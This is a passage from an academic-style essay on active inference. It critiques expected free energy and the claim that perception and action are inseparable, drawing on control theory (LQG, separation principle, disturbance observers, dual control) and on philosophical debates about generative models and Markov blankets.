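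The two forms give different values once the agent has learned something. After one reading from the reliable cue, the agent is 90% sure of the side. A second reading would yield 0.21 bits on average, and if it agrees with the first, a third would yield only 0.03. In the risk-and-ambiguity form, the cue's advantage stays at 0.53 bits for every reading because the cue is still just as clear. That form favors clear signals whether or not the agent can still learn from them. In their 2024 paper, Da Costa and colleagues make a related comparison to someone who has lost her keys at night and searches first under the streetlight.

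Adding a third option brings back the original objection. In a dark corner, the agent observes darkness whichever side holds the object. With no cost on either cue and no preference among the three places, the scores at the start are:

| Option | Flat preferences over states (risk + ambiguity) | Flat preferences over outcomes (outcome cost − information gain) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable cue | 0.47 | 1.05 |
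| Uninformative cue | 1 | 1.58 |
| Dark corner | 0 | 1.58 |

The first column omits a constant shared by all three options. With flat preferences over states, the dark corner is the best option because ambiguity measures only noise, and the corner's observations contain none, even though they are uninformative. The reliable cue is best when preferences over outcomes are flat, since it is the only option that provides information.

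Seth and colleagues' answer therefore depends on which form a model uses. It also weakens as an agent gains experience, because in an unchanging world the agent eventually runs out of things to learn. Its preferences then have to keep it out of the dark room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* says that expected free energy "elegantly solves" the dark room problem, but its explanation, that humans don't expect to spend long in dark rooms, is essentially Friston's reply from 2012.

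### One objective or two

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) writes separate formulas for variational and expected free energy, but concludes that the theory describes perception, learning and action with "a single free-energy function". Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) instead refer to "two complementary objective functions", one measuring how well the model fits past observations and the other scoring future actions.

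The second description is more accurate, and a short calculation shows why. The most direct way to extend variational free energy into the future would be to work out its value after each observation that might arrive, with preferences in place of the world model, and then take the average:

E_Q[ ln Q(s | o, π) − ln C(s, o) ]

The average future free energy differs from G only in using the belief after the observation, Q(s | o, π), instead of the belief before it, Q(s | π). G therefore equals the average future free energy minus the information gain.

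In the two-cue example, the average future free energy is 1 bit for either cue, so an agent that minimised it would not care which one it consulted. The agent's curiosity comes entirely from the subtraction. Seth and colleagues say that the terms that reward information "arise naturally" and that nobody has to bolt them on. They do follow from the definition of G, but they do not follow from minimising variational free energy over future observations. Seth and colleagues come close to acknowledging this when they say that one can express expected free energy through several different functionals, or formulas of this general kind, and that experiments could distinguish between them. They cite a paper by Millidge and colleagues titled *Whence the expected free energy?*

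The one-objective reading holds for the 2010 equations, in which belief and action both followed the slope of F, but not in the same sense for later models, where perception minimises F and action minimises G. Adding F and G together and calling the sum one objective would be weak support for the reading, because the same can be done with the objectives of an estimator and a controller that have nothing else in common.

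### Replacing the rule for action

If the two objectives are separate, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, did this in a simple simulation. An agent lives on a five-by-five grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. It loses one unit of energy per step, regains fifteen when it lands on available food, and dies at zero. It can tell whether a source holds food only by standing on it. Elsewhere it relies on a belief, which it updates by Bayes' rule. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote show that in this world the update is the same as minimising variational free energy.

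They then combined this way of updating beliefs with three rules for action. The first minimised expected free energy, with flat preferences except for an aversion to running out of energy. The second was the *maximum occupancy principle*, which contains no preferences. An agent following it keeps as many future paths open as possible, and avoids death only because a dead agent has no options left. The third was *empowerment*, under which the agent seeks states where its actions have the most influence on what it will observe.

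With deterministic choices, the expected-free-energy agent settled near one food source, and the empowerment agent did roughly the same. The maximum occupancy agent travelled between the sources when it was well fed and headed more directly for food when its energy ran low. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also varied how much randomness they allowed in the expected-free-energy agent's choices. At the setting where this agent and the maximum occupancy agent had similar lifespans and similarly random choices, the maximum occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the sources per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the expected-free-energy agent.

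The agent has a built-in preference for information but still stays at home, for two reasons. On a food source, it sees for certain whether food is present, whereas in most of the grid both its observations are random with even odds, so leaving adds a bit of ambiguity. Staying also provides information. In one version of the simulation, each source has a 20% chance of changing at every step, regardless of where the agent is. Checking the same source again therefore yields about 0.72 bits per step, while a visit to the other source takes eight steps and reveals at most one bit about it.

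The grid was deliberately simple, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect an active inference agent to explore more widely in a world where many things are uncertain. They also see active inference and maximum occupancy as partly related, citing *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, which argues that the two differ mainly in whether the constraint that keeps the agent alive is explicit. Even so, the simulation bears on the one-mechanism reading, because the same perceptual module worked with three different planners and nothing in how the agent formed beliefs determined which planner it should have.

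### A derivation from physics

The best defence of expected free energy is that it follows from physical assumptions. Da Costa and colleagues (2024) divide a system into an environment and an agent, and divide the agent into what it observes and what it does. They call an agent *precise* if the environment's full path determines the agent's observations and actions. They argue that large organisms are precise because they obey classical mechanics. For a precise agent, the expected free energy of a course of action equals its negative log probability, so the agent is most likely to take the actions with the lowest expected free energy.

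The result has a short proof when there are finitely many possible paths. Let h be the agent's history, a its future actions, o its observations and s the environment's path. Since s determines o, P(s, o | h) equals P(s | h). Since s also determines a, P(s | a, h) equals P(s | h) / P(a | h) for any path on which the agent takes the actions a. Expected free energy is the average of ln P(s | a, h) − ln P(s, o | h). The ln P(s | h) terms cancel, leaving −ln P(a | h).

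The result's meaning depends on the term P(s, o | h), which Da Costa and colleagues interpret as the agent's preferences. Mathematically, it is just the probability of what will happen given the agent's history, so a man who reliably drinks too much would count as preferring to drink too much. The theorem therefore describes whatever a precise agent tends to do, which is why Da Costa and colleagues can say that any reinforcement learning agent that meets the assumptions behaves like some active inference agent. Sun and Firestone's worry about a theory that fits every behaviour applies here too. The theorem also doesn't cover preferences that a designer writes down by hand, as Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did.

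The finite case has a further difficulty. If the environment's path fixes the observations, they contain no noise given the path, so ambiguity is zero and only risk remains. Ambiguity would matter in a model that leaves out some of the environment's detail. Such a model is a reasonable description of an animal's knowledge, but Da Costa and colleagues say their paper does not consider the agent's own representations. The derivation gives a principled reason to use expected free energy to describe behaviour, but it does not show that brains calculate it or that it is the quantity perception minimises.

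### Belief and desire come apart again

Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that there is "no essential difference" between desires and beliefs, and that direction of fit is open to constant negotiation. Models based on expected free energy are hard to reconcile with this view because they represent predictions and preferences separately. Da Costa and colleagues specify an agent by a prediction model and a preference model. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, list three components: a model of how the environment changes, a model of what the sensors will register, and a "preference prior" over the states the agent would like to be in. They also explain that "surprise" in this framework means both unexpected and undesirable.

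The separation solves the problem of pessimistic predictions. Suppose the man going out tonight thinks he has an 80% chance of drinking too much if he takes plenty of cash and a 20% chance if he takes little. His preference model assigns a 5% probability to drinking too much. The risk is then 2.75 bits with plenty of cash and 0.20 bits with little, so he takes little. His pessimistic prediction doesn't fulfil itself, because the model compares it with a separate statement of what he wants. Sun and Firestone's objection fails against this model, but only because the model contains something that behaves like a desire.

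The separation also counts against the agency reading. Two agents can share an accurate model of the world and act in opposite ways because their preferences differ, and the model does not determine which preferences either should have. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* similarly argues that minimising free energy produces an accurate fit to the world when the agent has no preferences, but a fit to what the agent values when it does.

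*Control as inference*, a method used by engineers, also treats action as inference and keeps value outside the world model from the start. The designer typically adds a variable for whether each step succeeds, with a probability of success that rises with the reward. The program then infers which actions are likely, given that every step succeeds. The designer can change the rewards without changing the world model.

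According to Da Costa and colleagues, control as inference minimises risk but not ambiguity. In the two-cue example, the risk is zero for both cues, so such an agent would have no reason to favour the reliable one unless a later reward depended on choosing the correct side. The two approaches differ less over desire than they first appear to, because Da Costa and colleagues note that log probabilities under the preference model correspond to utilities, so an engineer could translate a reward into a preference and back. Unlike control as inference, expected free energy favours clear or informative observations even when no reward depends on them.

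### Choosing what to measure

In *Active inference and deep generative modeling for cognitive ultrasound*, Van Sloun (2024) proposes medical ultrasound scanners that choose their own pulses. The scanner holds a belief about the patient's anatomy, predicts what each possible pulse would reveal, sends the most informative one, and updates its belief from the echo. Pointing the beam and deciding which lines of the image to scan both count as actions. The scanner scores each action by its information gain, as in the cue example, but for images with many thousands of pixels. Van Sloun gives the scanner no other preferences about what it finds.

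These actions determine what the scanner measures, but in its model they don't affect the state of the tissue. The pulse does send pressure waves through the tissue, as van Sloun acknowledges, but the model treats this as part of the measurement. Unlike the heater in the earlier example, which lowered its error by warming the room, the scanner cannot improve its score by altering the patient. It chooses its data, so its inference isn't passive. But if an agent is a system that selects its outputs for their predicted effects on the world, the scanner is at most a borderline case.

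The scanner must act to get good data about *this* patient, but its general model of anatomy can come from existing images, much as Hu's model of the road came from recordings of another driver. The data reading can conflate these two points.

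## A test from control theory, 2017 to 2020

The one-mechanism reading is a claim about what people can build, so control theory bears on it directly. A controller for a rocket or a chemical plant usually has to work from noisy measurements. In 1960 Rudolf Kalman proposed that the controller first compute the best estimate of the system's state and then choose a control signal from that estimate. The *separation principle* gives conditions under which the best estimator and the best controller can be designed separately and, when joined, perform at least as well as any other design.

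In *The modularity of action and perception revisited*, Baltieri and Buckley (2018) tested active inference against the principle. They argued that active inference breaks one of the principle's conditions, and that perception and action in an active inference system are therefore not separable.

### Five conditions

Baltieri and Buckley list the conditions as follows:

1. The system's dynamics and its measurements are linear.
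2. The noise in both is Gaussian, meaning that it follows the normal distribution.
3. The designer knows the variances of the noise.
4. The cost to be minimised is quadratic, for example the squared distance from a target plus the squared effort.
5. The estimator has access to every input that affects the system, including the controller's own commands.

When these conditions hold, the best estimator is a *Kalman filter*. It predicts the next state from a model, then corrects that prediction by a fraction of the difference between the predicted and actual measurements. The best controller is a *linear-quadratic regulator*, which applies a correction proportional to the estimated deviation from the target. Engineers call the combination LQG, for linear-quadratic-Gaussian.

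The heater example shows what the fifth condition does. Suppose the room's temperature is x, and each hour the heater adds u degrees and the weather adds some random noise, w. The filter holds an estimate m and knows u, so it predicts m + u. The error in its prediction is

(x + u + w) − (m + u) = (x − m) + w

The command u cancels out of the error, so the estimate is equally accurate however the controller uses the heater. The designer of the filter can therefore ignore the controller's aims. If the filter did not know u, the command would stay in the error.

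This cancellation is not quite a proof for systems that run in continuous time. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, explain that many early treatments assumed that the estimator's uncertainty does not depend on the control. A nonlinear controller might extract more information from the data, and a proof has to rule this out. Georgiou and Lindquist do so for controllers whose feedback equations have a unique solution for every possible course of the noise. Their proof also covers non-Gaussian noise, including noise with sudden jumps. They add that W. M. Wonham had already proved a version with a more general cost function. Separation can therefore hold without some of the conditions that Baltieri and Buckley call necessary as well as sufficient.

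### The missing copy of the command

Baltieri and Buckley criticize a view of the mind that goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who proposed in 1983 that perceptual and motor systems are *modules*. Modules use a restricted store of information and cannot draw on a person's wider beliefs and desires. Susan Hurley later named this view the "classical sandwich", with cognition as the filling between perception and action. Critics often reply that organisms are in constant feedback with their surroundings. Baltieri and Buckley think this reply is not enough, because an LQG controller is also in constant feedback and still estimates before it acts.

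Baltieri and Buckley ask whether an organism could meet the five conditions. It might meet four of them approximately, although bodies and environments are not linear, their noise may not be Gaussian, and it is unclear whether brains know the noise variances or minimise a quadratic cost. Baltieri and Buckley argue that the fifth condition, known inputs, cannot be approximated, because the estimator either receives a copy of the motor command or does not.

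Neuroscientists call this copy the efference copy, an idea that Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed in 1950. Researchers have long known that signals travel from motor to sensory areas of the brain, but they disagree about what information the signals carry. Because active inference does not use the copy, Baltieri and Buckley conclude that perception and action are "intimately entangled" in such a system.

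The conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. The separation principle guarantees that separate modules are optimal when its conditions hold, but it does not establish what happens when a condition fails. An engineer can still build separate modules without an efference copy, but loses the guarantee that no other design would do better.

The copy is also probably not all or nothing, since it could arrive late, contain errors or cover only some of the muscles. An estimator can also get the same information in other ways. For instance, it can calculate the total force on an object of known mass if a sensor measures the object's acceleration.

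### The block on a frictionless surface

In 2019 Baltieri and Buckley tested the two designs on a standard problem, the *double integrator*. A 1 kg block slides on a frictionless surface, and the controller must bring it to rest at a target point. They started five blocks at random positions and velocities, with a standard deviation of 300 for both, while the sensor noise had a standard deviation of 1.

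The modular design was an LQG controller that had the correct model of the block. It brought all five blocks to the target, and its filter tracked their positions and velocities accurately. Baltieri and Buckley then added an external force that the filter's model left out. The blocks approached the target at first but moved away from it once the force began. The controller slowed them down but did not bring them back, and the filter's estimates became inaccurate.

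Baltieri and Buckley present these results as graphs, but their settings let us calculate the effect of a constant force of 1 newton. Without noise, the block comes to rest 5.9 metres from the target. The filter estimates that the block is 4.9 metres away and, because its model cannot otherwise account for the readings, that it is moving towards the target at 1.3 metres per second. The controller therefore pushes less than it would if the filter correctly estimated the block's speed as zero.

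The active inference controller relied on the imaginary spring described earlier and an imaginary damper that slows the block. Its estimates of position and velocity were very inaccurate, yet all five blocks reached the target. When the external force arrived, the controller cancelled it and kept the blocks under control.

The active inference controller's better performance may not be due to its nonmodular design, because the two controllers also differed in several other ways. The active inference controller sensed position, velocity and acceleration, while the LQG controller sensed only position and velocity. They also used different kinds of action rules.

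### Why the action rule is PID control

Let y, y′ and y″ be the measured position, velocity and acceleration, and let m, m′ and m″ be the controller's estimates of them. In the simulation, the force a changes at the rate

da/dt = −p₀(y − m) − p₁(y′ − m′) − p₂(y″ − m″)

where p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the precisions of the three measurements. The rule sets how fast the force changes, so the force itself is the sum of these changes over time. If the estimates stay close to the target values of zero, adding up the velocities gives the position and adding up the accelerations gives the velocity. Apart from a constant, the force is then

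a = −p₀ ∫ y dt − p₁ y − p₂ y′

This is a *PID controller*, named for its proportional, integral and derivative terms. The proportional term responds to the present error, the derivative term to how fast the error is changing, and the integral term to the total error so far. The integral term compensates for the external force. As long as the force holds the block away from the target, the total keeps growing and the controller pushes harder. Once the block is back at the target, the total stops changing and the integral term supplies exactly the push needed to cancel the force.

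Baltieri and Buckley themselves attribute the result to integral control. They also cite evidence that the bacterium *E. coli* uses integral feedback to adapt to chemicals in its surroundings. Deriving a familiar engineering design from free energy is interesting, but an integral term does not require mixing goals into estimates, and an engineer could add one to a modular controller. The simulation therefore shows that a controller with an integral term handles an unknown steady force better than one without, but not whether modularity caused the LQG controller's failure.

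### Adding the unknown force to the model

Baltieri and Buckley anticipate that someone might fix the LQG controller by having it estimate the force. They object that Kalman–Bucy filters, the continuous-time version of the Kalman filter, "cannot estimate inputs". That is true of a filter whose model contains no unknown input. Control engineers usually solve this by adding the unknown force to the model as another hidden state for the filter to estimate.

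*Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020) describes the most standard way to compensate for a wrong model as adding a disturbance, d, which the model assumes will stay the same from one step to the next. The method works only if the measurements can distinguish a lasting disturbance from the other hidden states, a condition that Pannocchia and Rawlings stated precisely in 2003. The block satisfies this condition because, if the controller is pushing it and it stays still, some other force must be pushing back equally hard. *Bias-Variance Trade-off in Kalman Filter-Based Disturbance Observers* (2024) gives the equations for such a filter and notes that a designer who knows more about the disturbance can replace the constant model with another.

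Estimating the force is only half of the repair, as the same calculation for a constant force of 1 newton shows:

| LQG design | Estimated distance from target | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.9 m | 5.9 m |
| Filter estimates the force, controller ignores it | 2 m | 2 m |
| Filter estimates the force, controller subtracts it | 0 m | 0 m |

In the middle row the filter is exactly right, but the controller still pushes only in proportion to the distance, and its push balances the force at 2 metres. *Interaction Dynamics MPC for Knee Rehabilitation Exoskeletons* (2026) makes the same point about a powered leg brace and a patient's unknown push. It attributes the removal of the constant error to the controller adjusting its target for the disturbance, not to the estimate alone.

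The repaired design is still modular, since the filter passes one more number to the controller, which subtracts it. *Toward Interaction Dynamics* (2026) describes a related design for robots that people can push. The design leaves the ordinary linear regulator unchanged and compensates for the estimated force separately. The repair also does not depend on a Kalman filter. According to *Interaction Dynamics for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), any estimator will do if its errors average to zero in the long run and the measurements contain enough information about the disturbance.

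The estimated disturbance is a running total of the filter's past prediction errors, each multiplied by a gain. The repaired LQG controller and the active inference controller therefore cancel a steady force in much the same way, but only the LQG controller ends up with an accurate estimate. Both may lag behind a force that changes quickly, because a running total takes time to build up. The exoskeleton paper lists further assumptions behind its guarantee, including that the disturbance is constant and that the estimator converges.

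*Simultaneous Input and State Estimation for Linear Time-Varying Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems* (Yong, Zhu and Frazzoli, 2016) gives a more general result. Yong and colleagues assume nothing about how the unknown inputs evolve, and prove that the measurements alone are then generally not enough to recover those inputs. Their filter also needs either an additional measurement with information about how fast the state is changing, or inputs that vary smoothly enough. The active inference controller's acceleration sensor already provided the additional measurement. When either condition is met, Yong and colleagues show that a separation principle holds even with unknown inputs, so an engineer can combine their filter with any separately designed stable controller and the whole system will be stable.

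That result concerns stability and does not show that the combination is optimal. Yong and colleagues also assume that the filter knows the controller's commands, so their result addresses external forces but not a missing efference copy. Baltieri and Buckley's simulation does not test a missing copy either, because the LQG controller had its copy throughout and failed when the external force appeared.

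Without a copy of the commands, the estimator could treat them as part of the unknown force. If it had no acceleration sensor, it would detect each command only after the block had begun to respond, so its estimates would lag. It would perform worse than an estimator with a copy, but it would still be separate from the controller.

### A mirror of the world and a vehicle that seeks light

Baltieri and Buckley accept that an active inference system can estimate the world accurately, but say it then cannot act, because with no prediction errors left for action to remove, it becomes "a simple mirror of its world". The heater with no prior expectation was such a system, and their concession counts against the agency reading for the same reason.

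Accurate estimation does not exclude action in general. Like the thermostat, the LQG controller with the force included stores its target separately from its estimate, so it can move the block without the misrepresentation that Wiese considers necessary for action.

Even some active inference systems combine accurate estimates with action. *An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2017) simulates a small wheeled vehicle that drives towards a light. The vehicle has two motors, two noisy light sensors and a speed reading from each wheel. Its generative model contains only four quantities, one for each light sensor and one for each wheel's speed, and represents neither the light's position nor the vehicle's.

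The vehicle's prior beliefs link each wheel to the light sensor on the opposite side, so it expects the speed of its right wheel to match the brightness at its left sensor. When the light is on the left, the right wheel speeds up and the vehicle turns left, towards the light. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had described a vehicle with this crossed wiring and called its behaviour aggressive, because it accelerates as it approaches the light.

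Ten simulated vehicles with random starting positions and orientations behaved in this way. Free energy reached its minimum within a tenth of a second, while the vehicle took about two seconds to reach the light, so reaching the light did nothing to lower free energy. The model contains no preferred level of brightness, and free energy is low whenever the wheels turn at the speeds predicted from the light readings. By changing the links between light readings and wheel speeds, Baltieri and Buckley also produced vehicles that fled from the light or slowed down beside it.

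The model "bears little resemblance" to the vehicle's environment, and Baltieri and Buckley accept that one could deny it is a generative model, since it does not predict the sensory data well. The vehicle is good evidence that useful behaviour does not require an accurate model of the world. But the agency reading claims instead that an accurate model is enough for agency, and a simple vehicle with a poor model cannot support that.

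The vehicle is also more modular than its underlying theory suggests. To make it move, Baltieri and Buckley set high precision on the light sensors, lower precision on the links between light and wheels, and the lowest precision on the sensed wheel speeds. The equations then reduce approximately to three steps. The light estimate follows the light sensor, the expected wheel speed follows the light estimate, and the motor follows the expected wheel speed. Information flows through the vehicle only from perception to action, and only the environment closes the loop. The vehicle can act and still estimate the light accurately because its false expectations are about its wheels. When Baltieri and Buckley instead gave the sensed wheel speeds high precision and the links low precision, the vehicle still estimated the light but stopped moving.

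### An estimator does not need to know the goal

The five conditions make estimation and control unusually simple, but a looser form of separation holds far more widely. It relies on a *belief state*, the probability distribution over a system's hidden states given everything observed and done so far. Write b(s) for the present belief in state s. After the system takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief in each possible next state s′:

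b_new(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The formula contains the old belief, a model of how actions change the state and a model of the sensors, but no cost, reward or target. Two systems with the same models and the same history of actions and observations should therefore arrive at the same belief, even if they have opposite goals.

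*Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) presents the separation principle in a general form that does not require linear dynamics, Gaussian noise or a quadratic cost. An estimation policy turns the data into a belief state, and an actuation policy turns the belief state into a control signal. Separating the two does not reduce performance. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's simulation used this kind of separation, with three planners that shared the same belief.

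Under the five conditions, the controller can also work with much less than the whole belief. Under *certainty equivalence*, it acts as if the single best estimate were the truth. This is optimal in the LQG case, but not in general. With the object hidden with equal probability on the left or the right, the average position is the middle, so a controller that received only the average would search where the object cannot be. A controller that received the whole belief could try one side and then the other.

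Exact beliefs often take too much computation, and a system with limited resources may do better with a model biased towards the behaviour it needs. This gives designers a practical reason to let goals influence estimation, but it does not show that they have to.

### Actions that change what a system learns

Perception and action can be computed separately and still depend on each other, because actions can determine how informative the data are. The control theorist Alexander Feldbaum recognised around 1960 that a controller of an uncertain process has to both steer the process and probe it to learn how to steer better. Engineers call this the *dual effect* of control. Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse formally defined the idea in 1974. Under their definition, control has no dual effect if it cannot change the remaining uncertainty about the state.

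Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study a very simple case:

y = θu + e

We can read it as a heater of unknown power θ. The controller chooses a setting u and measures the rise in temperature y, which includes noise e with a variance of 1. The measurement changes the variance of the controller's belief about θ from P to P / (1 + Pu²). If P = 1, a setting of 1 reduces the variance to 0.5 and a setting of 3 reduces it to 0.1. A setting of 0 leaves it at 1, because the heater is off and y contains only noise.

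Suppose the room is already at 20 degrees. A controller that treats its best estimate as the truth leaves the heater off and gets no new information about the heater's output. If a cold night is likely, it might do better to run the heater briefly now, to improve its estimate of how much heat will be available later. The estimator's uncertainty then affects which action the controller chooses, and that action affects the data it receives. But the formula for the new variance includes the heater setting and not the reason for choosing it, so the same estimator works whether or not the controller probes in this way.

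Control theorists describe this situation in two ways that sound contradictory. *Foundations of Value of Information* (2024) states that the dual effect couples estimation to control, so the separation principle no longer holds, whereas *Sensor Management* applies the principle to very general models. They differ largely over what "separation" means. With a dual effect, the controller and estimator can no longer be designed independently, because the controller's designer has to know how each action will change the estimator's uncertainty. The estimator's designer still does not need to know the goal, and the system can still run in two stages.

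Bar-Shalom and Tse also argued that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal exactly when there is no dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in half of the proof and gave a counterexample in which certainty equivalence is optimal even though actions change the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues explain how this can happen at a single step of planning. An action may produce information that does not change the expected future cost, so seeking it brings no benefit.

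*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) connects the dual effect to expected free energy. In a linear system with fixed Gaussian noise and forces that simply add to the motion, every action produces the same expected information gain. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries had already shown that an agent minimising expected free energy has no reason to explore in such a system. Corva regards this result as a rediscovery of certainty equivalence, fifty years later and in different vocabulary.

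Curiosity returns if the sensor works better in some places than in others. In Corva's example, the sensor's noise variance is 1 + x² at position x, and the agent's estimate of its position has a variance of 2 before the observation. If the agent stays at 0, it expects to gain about 0.55 nats of information (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If it moves to 2, it expects to gain only 0.17. These figures are approximate because they use the noise at the predicted position, but they show how moving can change how much an agent learns even when its movements follow linear rules.

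The sliding block had fixed sensor noise, and forces simply added to its motion. So in the version that the LQG controller modelled correctly, no push could make the block's position or velocity easier to estimate. Baltieri and Buckley were arguing for inseparability in a problem where action could not even change how informative the data were about the block's state.

The unknown heater supports the data reading better, because someone has to turn the heater on before anyone can learn its power. But the learner doesn't have to be the one who does it, as with Hu's recordings of an expert driver. An estimator given another person's record of settings and temperatures reaches the same belief as if it had chosen the settings itself, as long as that person's choices did not depend on knowledge of the heater that the estimator lacks.

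## Whether the model belongs to the organism or to its describer, 2013 to 2025

Baltieri and Buckley wrote a generative model for their light-seeking vehicle and derived the vehicle's behaviour from it. No one designs an animal this way, so when researchers explain an animal's behaviour with a generative model, they may be describing something that guides the animal or only summarising what it does. The difference matters for the agency reading because, if a model can exist only in a researcher's description, "having" one does not show that a system is an agent.

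### Where philosophers locate the model

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy places the model in the brain. On his view, the brain works behind a boundary, registering only the world's effects on the senses and having to infer their causes. He uses the term *self-evidencing* for the way a living system gathers evidence for its own model, partly by acting. But the model could still be a model without the action. Hohwy and Alex Kiefer describe a network that learns to map sensory input to its causes and back, and Rao and Ballard's network did something similar using only photographs. The brain Hohwy describes is an agent because it also controls muscles.

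Andy Clark, who took part in the dark room debate with Friston, agrees that the brain predicts but emphasises that it predicts in order to act. Such a brain may model only what it needs for the current task. This claim concerns which models are useful to creatures that already act, and leaves open whether something that cannot act would be an agent if it had a good model.

Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, think Hohwy and Clark both rely too much on Helmholtz's idea of perception as unconscious inference. They argue that the free energy principle applies to the whole animal in its surroundings, and that testing hypotheses is a poor description of what the animal does. They also point out that Friston applies "inference" even to bacteria, which makes the term too weak to support a theory of perception as reasoning.

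Bruineberg and colleagues give the example of a person with a temperature of 39.8 degrees. If her body came to expect 39.8, the prediction error would disappear, but she would soon die. She has to do something about the fever, such as going to a doctor. They call the improbability of a state, given what the body needs, *embodied surprisal*. They write that free energy is always greater than embodied surprisal, so an organism that minimises free energy implicitly minimises embodied surprisal too.

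The inequality between free energy and surprisal does not establish this, because it concerns surprisal under the animal's own model, which may be wrong about the animal's body. Bruineberg and colleagues imagine a mechanism that regulates temperature to 38 degrees in a body that needs 37. Suppose both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of half a degree. At 38 degrees, the surprisal under the animal's model is 0.23, and free energy can fall to the same value, but the embodied surprisal is 2.23. The animal can therefore minimise its free energy perfectly and still be too hot. Bruineberg and colleagues do require the two distributions to be compatible, and evolution may have made them so, but their compatibility is again a premise from biology.

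On their account, a generative model serves a living body with needs. This implies that an animal that only modelled its surroundings would die, but not that a model without a body would be an agent.

Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, come closest to claiming that perception and action are inseparable. They write that perception is a form of action and that the two "cannot be pulled apart". They distinguish the generative model from the belief Q, which they call the *recognition density*. The organism's internal states, such as its neural activity, encode the recognition density, but no brain state encodes the generative model. The organism *enacts* that model, meaning that its behaviour keeps it in the states the model makes probable.

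The opponents of Ramstead and colleagues include Kiefer, Hohwy and Paweł Gładziejewski, who compare the generative model to a map. A map resembles the territory in structure, and a traveller can use it to plan a route and can discover that it is wrong. Ramstead and colleagues accept that internal states may have some of these features, but deny that the generative model does. They say that before a person moves her hand, nothing in the world corresponds to the movement. A model that includes the movement expresses what ought to happen, which makes it more like a control system than a map.

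That describes expectations about one's own movements well, but expectations about the weather less so. It also does not show that perception and action are inseparable. Ramstead and colleagues reason that estimating the state of the world is one step in selecting a policy, but a step can still be a separate module, like the belief update that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's three planners shared. The generative model in Ramstead and colleagues' illustration consists of tables of probabilities and preferences. A computer that simulates an agent stores these tables in its memory, so at least some systems encode their generative models.

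Their view makes the agency reading true, but only by changing what "model" means. If a generative model exists only in adaptive behaviour, then anything that has one behaves adaptively. A weather program would have no generative model, however accurate its forecasts, so nobody could use the agency reading to argue that it is an agent.

### From a boundary to a belief

To say what lies inside an organism and what lies outside, proponents of the free energy principle use the *Markov blanket*, a concept from the study of networks of variables. Let μ stand for a system's internal states, η for external states and b for the states between them. The states b form a Markov blanket if

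P(μ, η | b) = P(μ | b) P(η | b)

Someone who knows the state of the Markov blanket, b, learns nothing more about the outside by looking at the inside. In a network diagram, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with seven variables. Five form the blanket of a sixth, so anyone who knows those five can ignore the seventh when predicting the sixth.

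Proponents then divide the blanket into *sensory states*, which external states influence but internal states do not, and *active states*, for which the reverse is true. In an animal these are roughly the sense organs and the muscles. In 2013 Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of interacting particles in which the internal states of a blanketed system came to carry information about the states outside it. Later work describes this as inference.

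A stone can illustrate the argument. Its surface is the blanket, its core is internal and the air is external. We can ignore the heat that the core gives back to the surface and assume that the core usually settles at the surface temperature. Suppose the air averages 15 degrees with a standard deviation of 5, and that sunshine and other influences make the surface differ from the air by a random amount with the same standard deviation. When the surface is at 25 degrees, the core is too, and the best estimate of the air temperature is 20, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. Each core temperature therefore corresponds to a distribution of air temperatures, and we can say that a core at 25 degrees "believes" that the air is at about 20.

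*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument in general form. Each history of the blanket has a most likely internal history and a probability distribution over external histories. If different blanket histories produce different internal histories, each internal history corresponds to one distribution over external histories. The paper defines the belief Q as that distribution. Q therefore equals the posterior by definition, so the divergence term in free energy is zero, and the internal history with the least surprisal also has the least free energy.

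This proof depends mostly on its definition of "belief". The thermometer in the earlier example started with a poor estimate and improved it, but the core of the stone has nothing to improve. Its "belief" is correct whenever it is at its most likely temperature, because the describer has defined the belief that way. If someone carries the stone to a desert where the air averages 30 degrees and varies as much as before, a core at 25 degrees "believes" that the air is at 27.5, although nothing inside the stone has changed.

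Proponents could answer that surroundings help determine the content of other representations too. The height of a column of mercury indicates a temperature only because somebody calibrated the scale. But a traveller newly arrived in the desert may misjudge the temperature until she adjusts, and we attribute a model to her partly to explain such mistakes. The stone makes no such mistakes, and its model changes as soon as the describer's statistics do, which is good evidence that the model belongs to the describer.

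### Mere and adaptive active inference

Kirchhoff and colleagues write that one can think of any system with a Markov blanket as a "rudimentary (or possibly sophisticated) 'agent'" that gathers evidence for its own existence. They recognise that this includes a great many systems. The seventeenth-century physicist Christiaan Huygens observed that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same movable beam gradually fall into step. The beam is the blanket between them, since each clock affects the other only by moving it. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe each pendulum as a generative model of the other, and say that the two infer each other.

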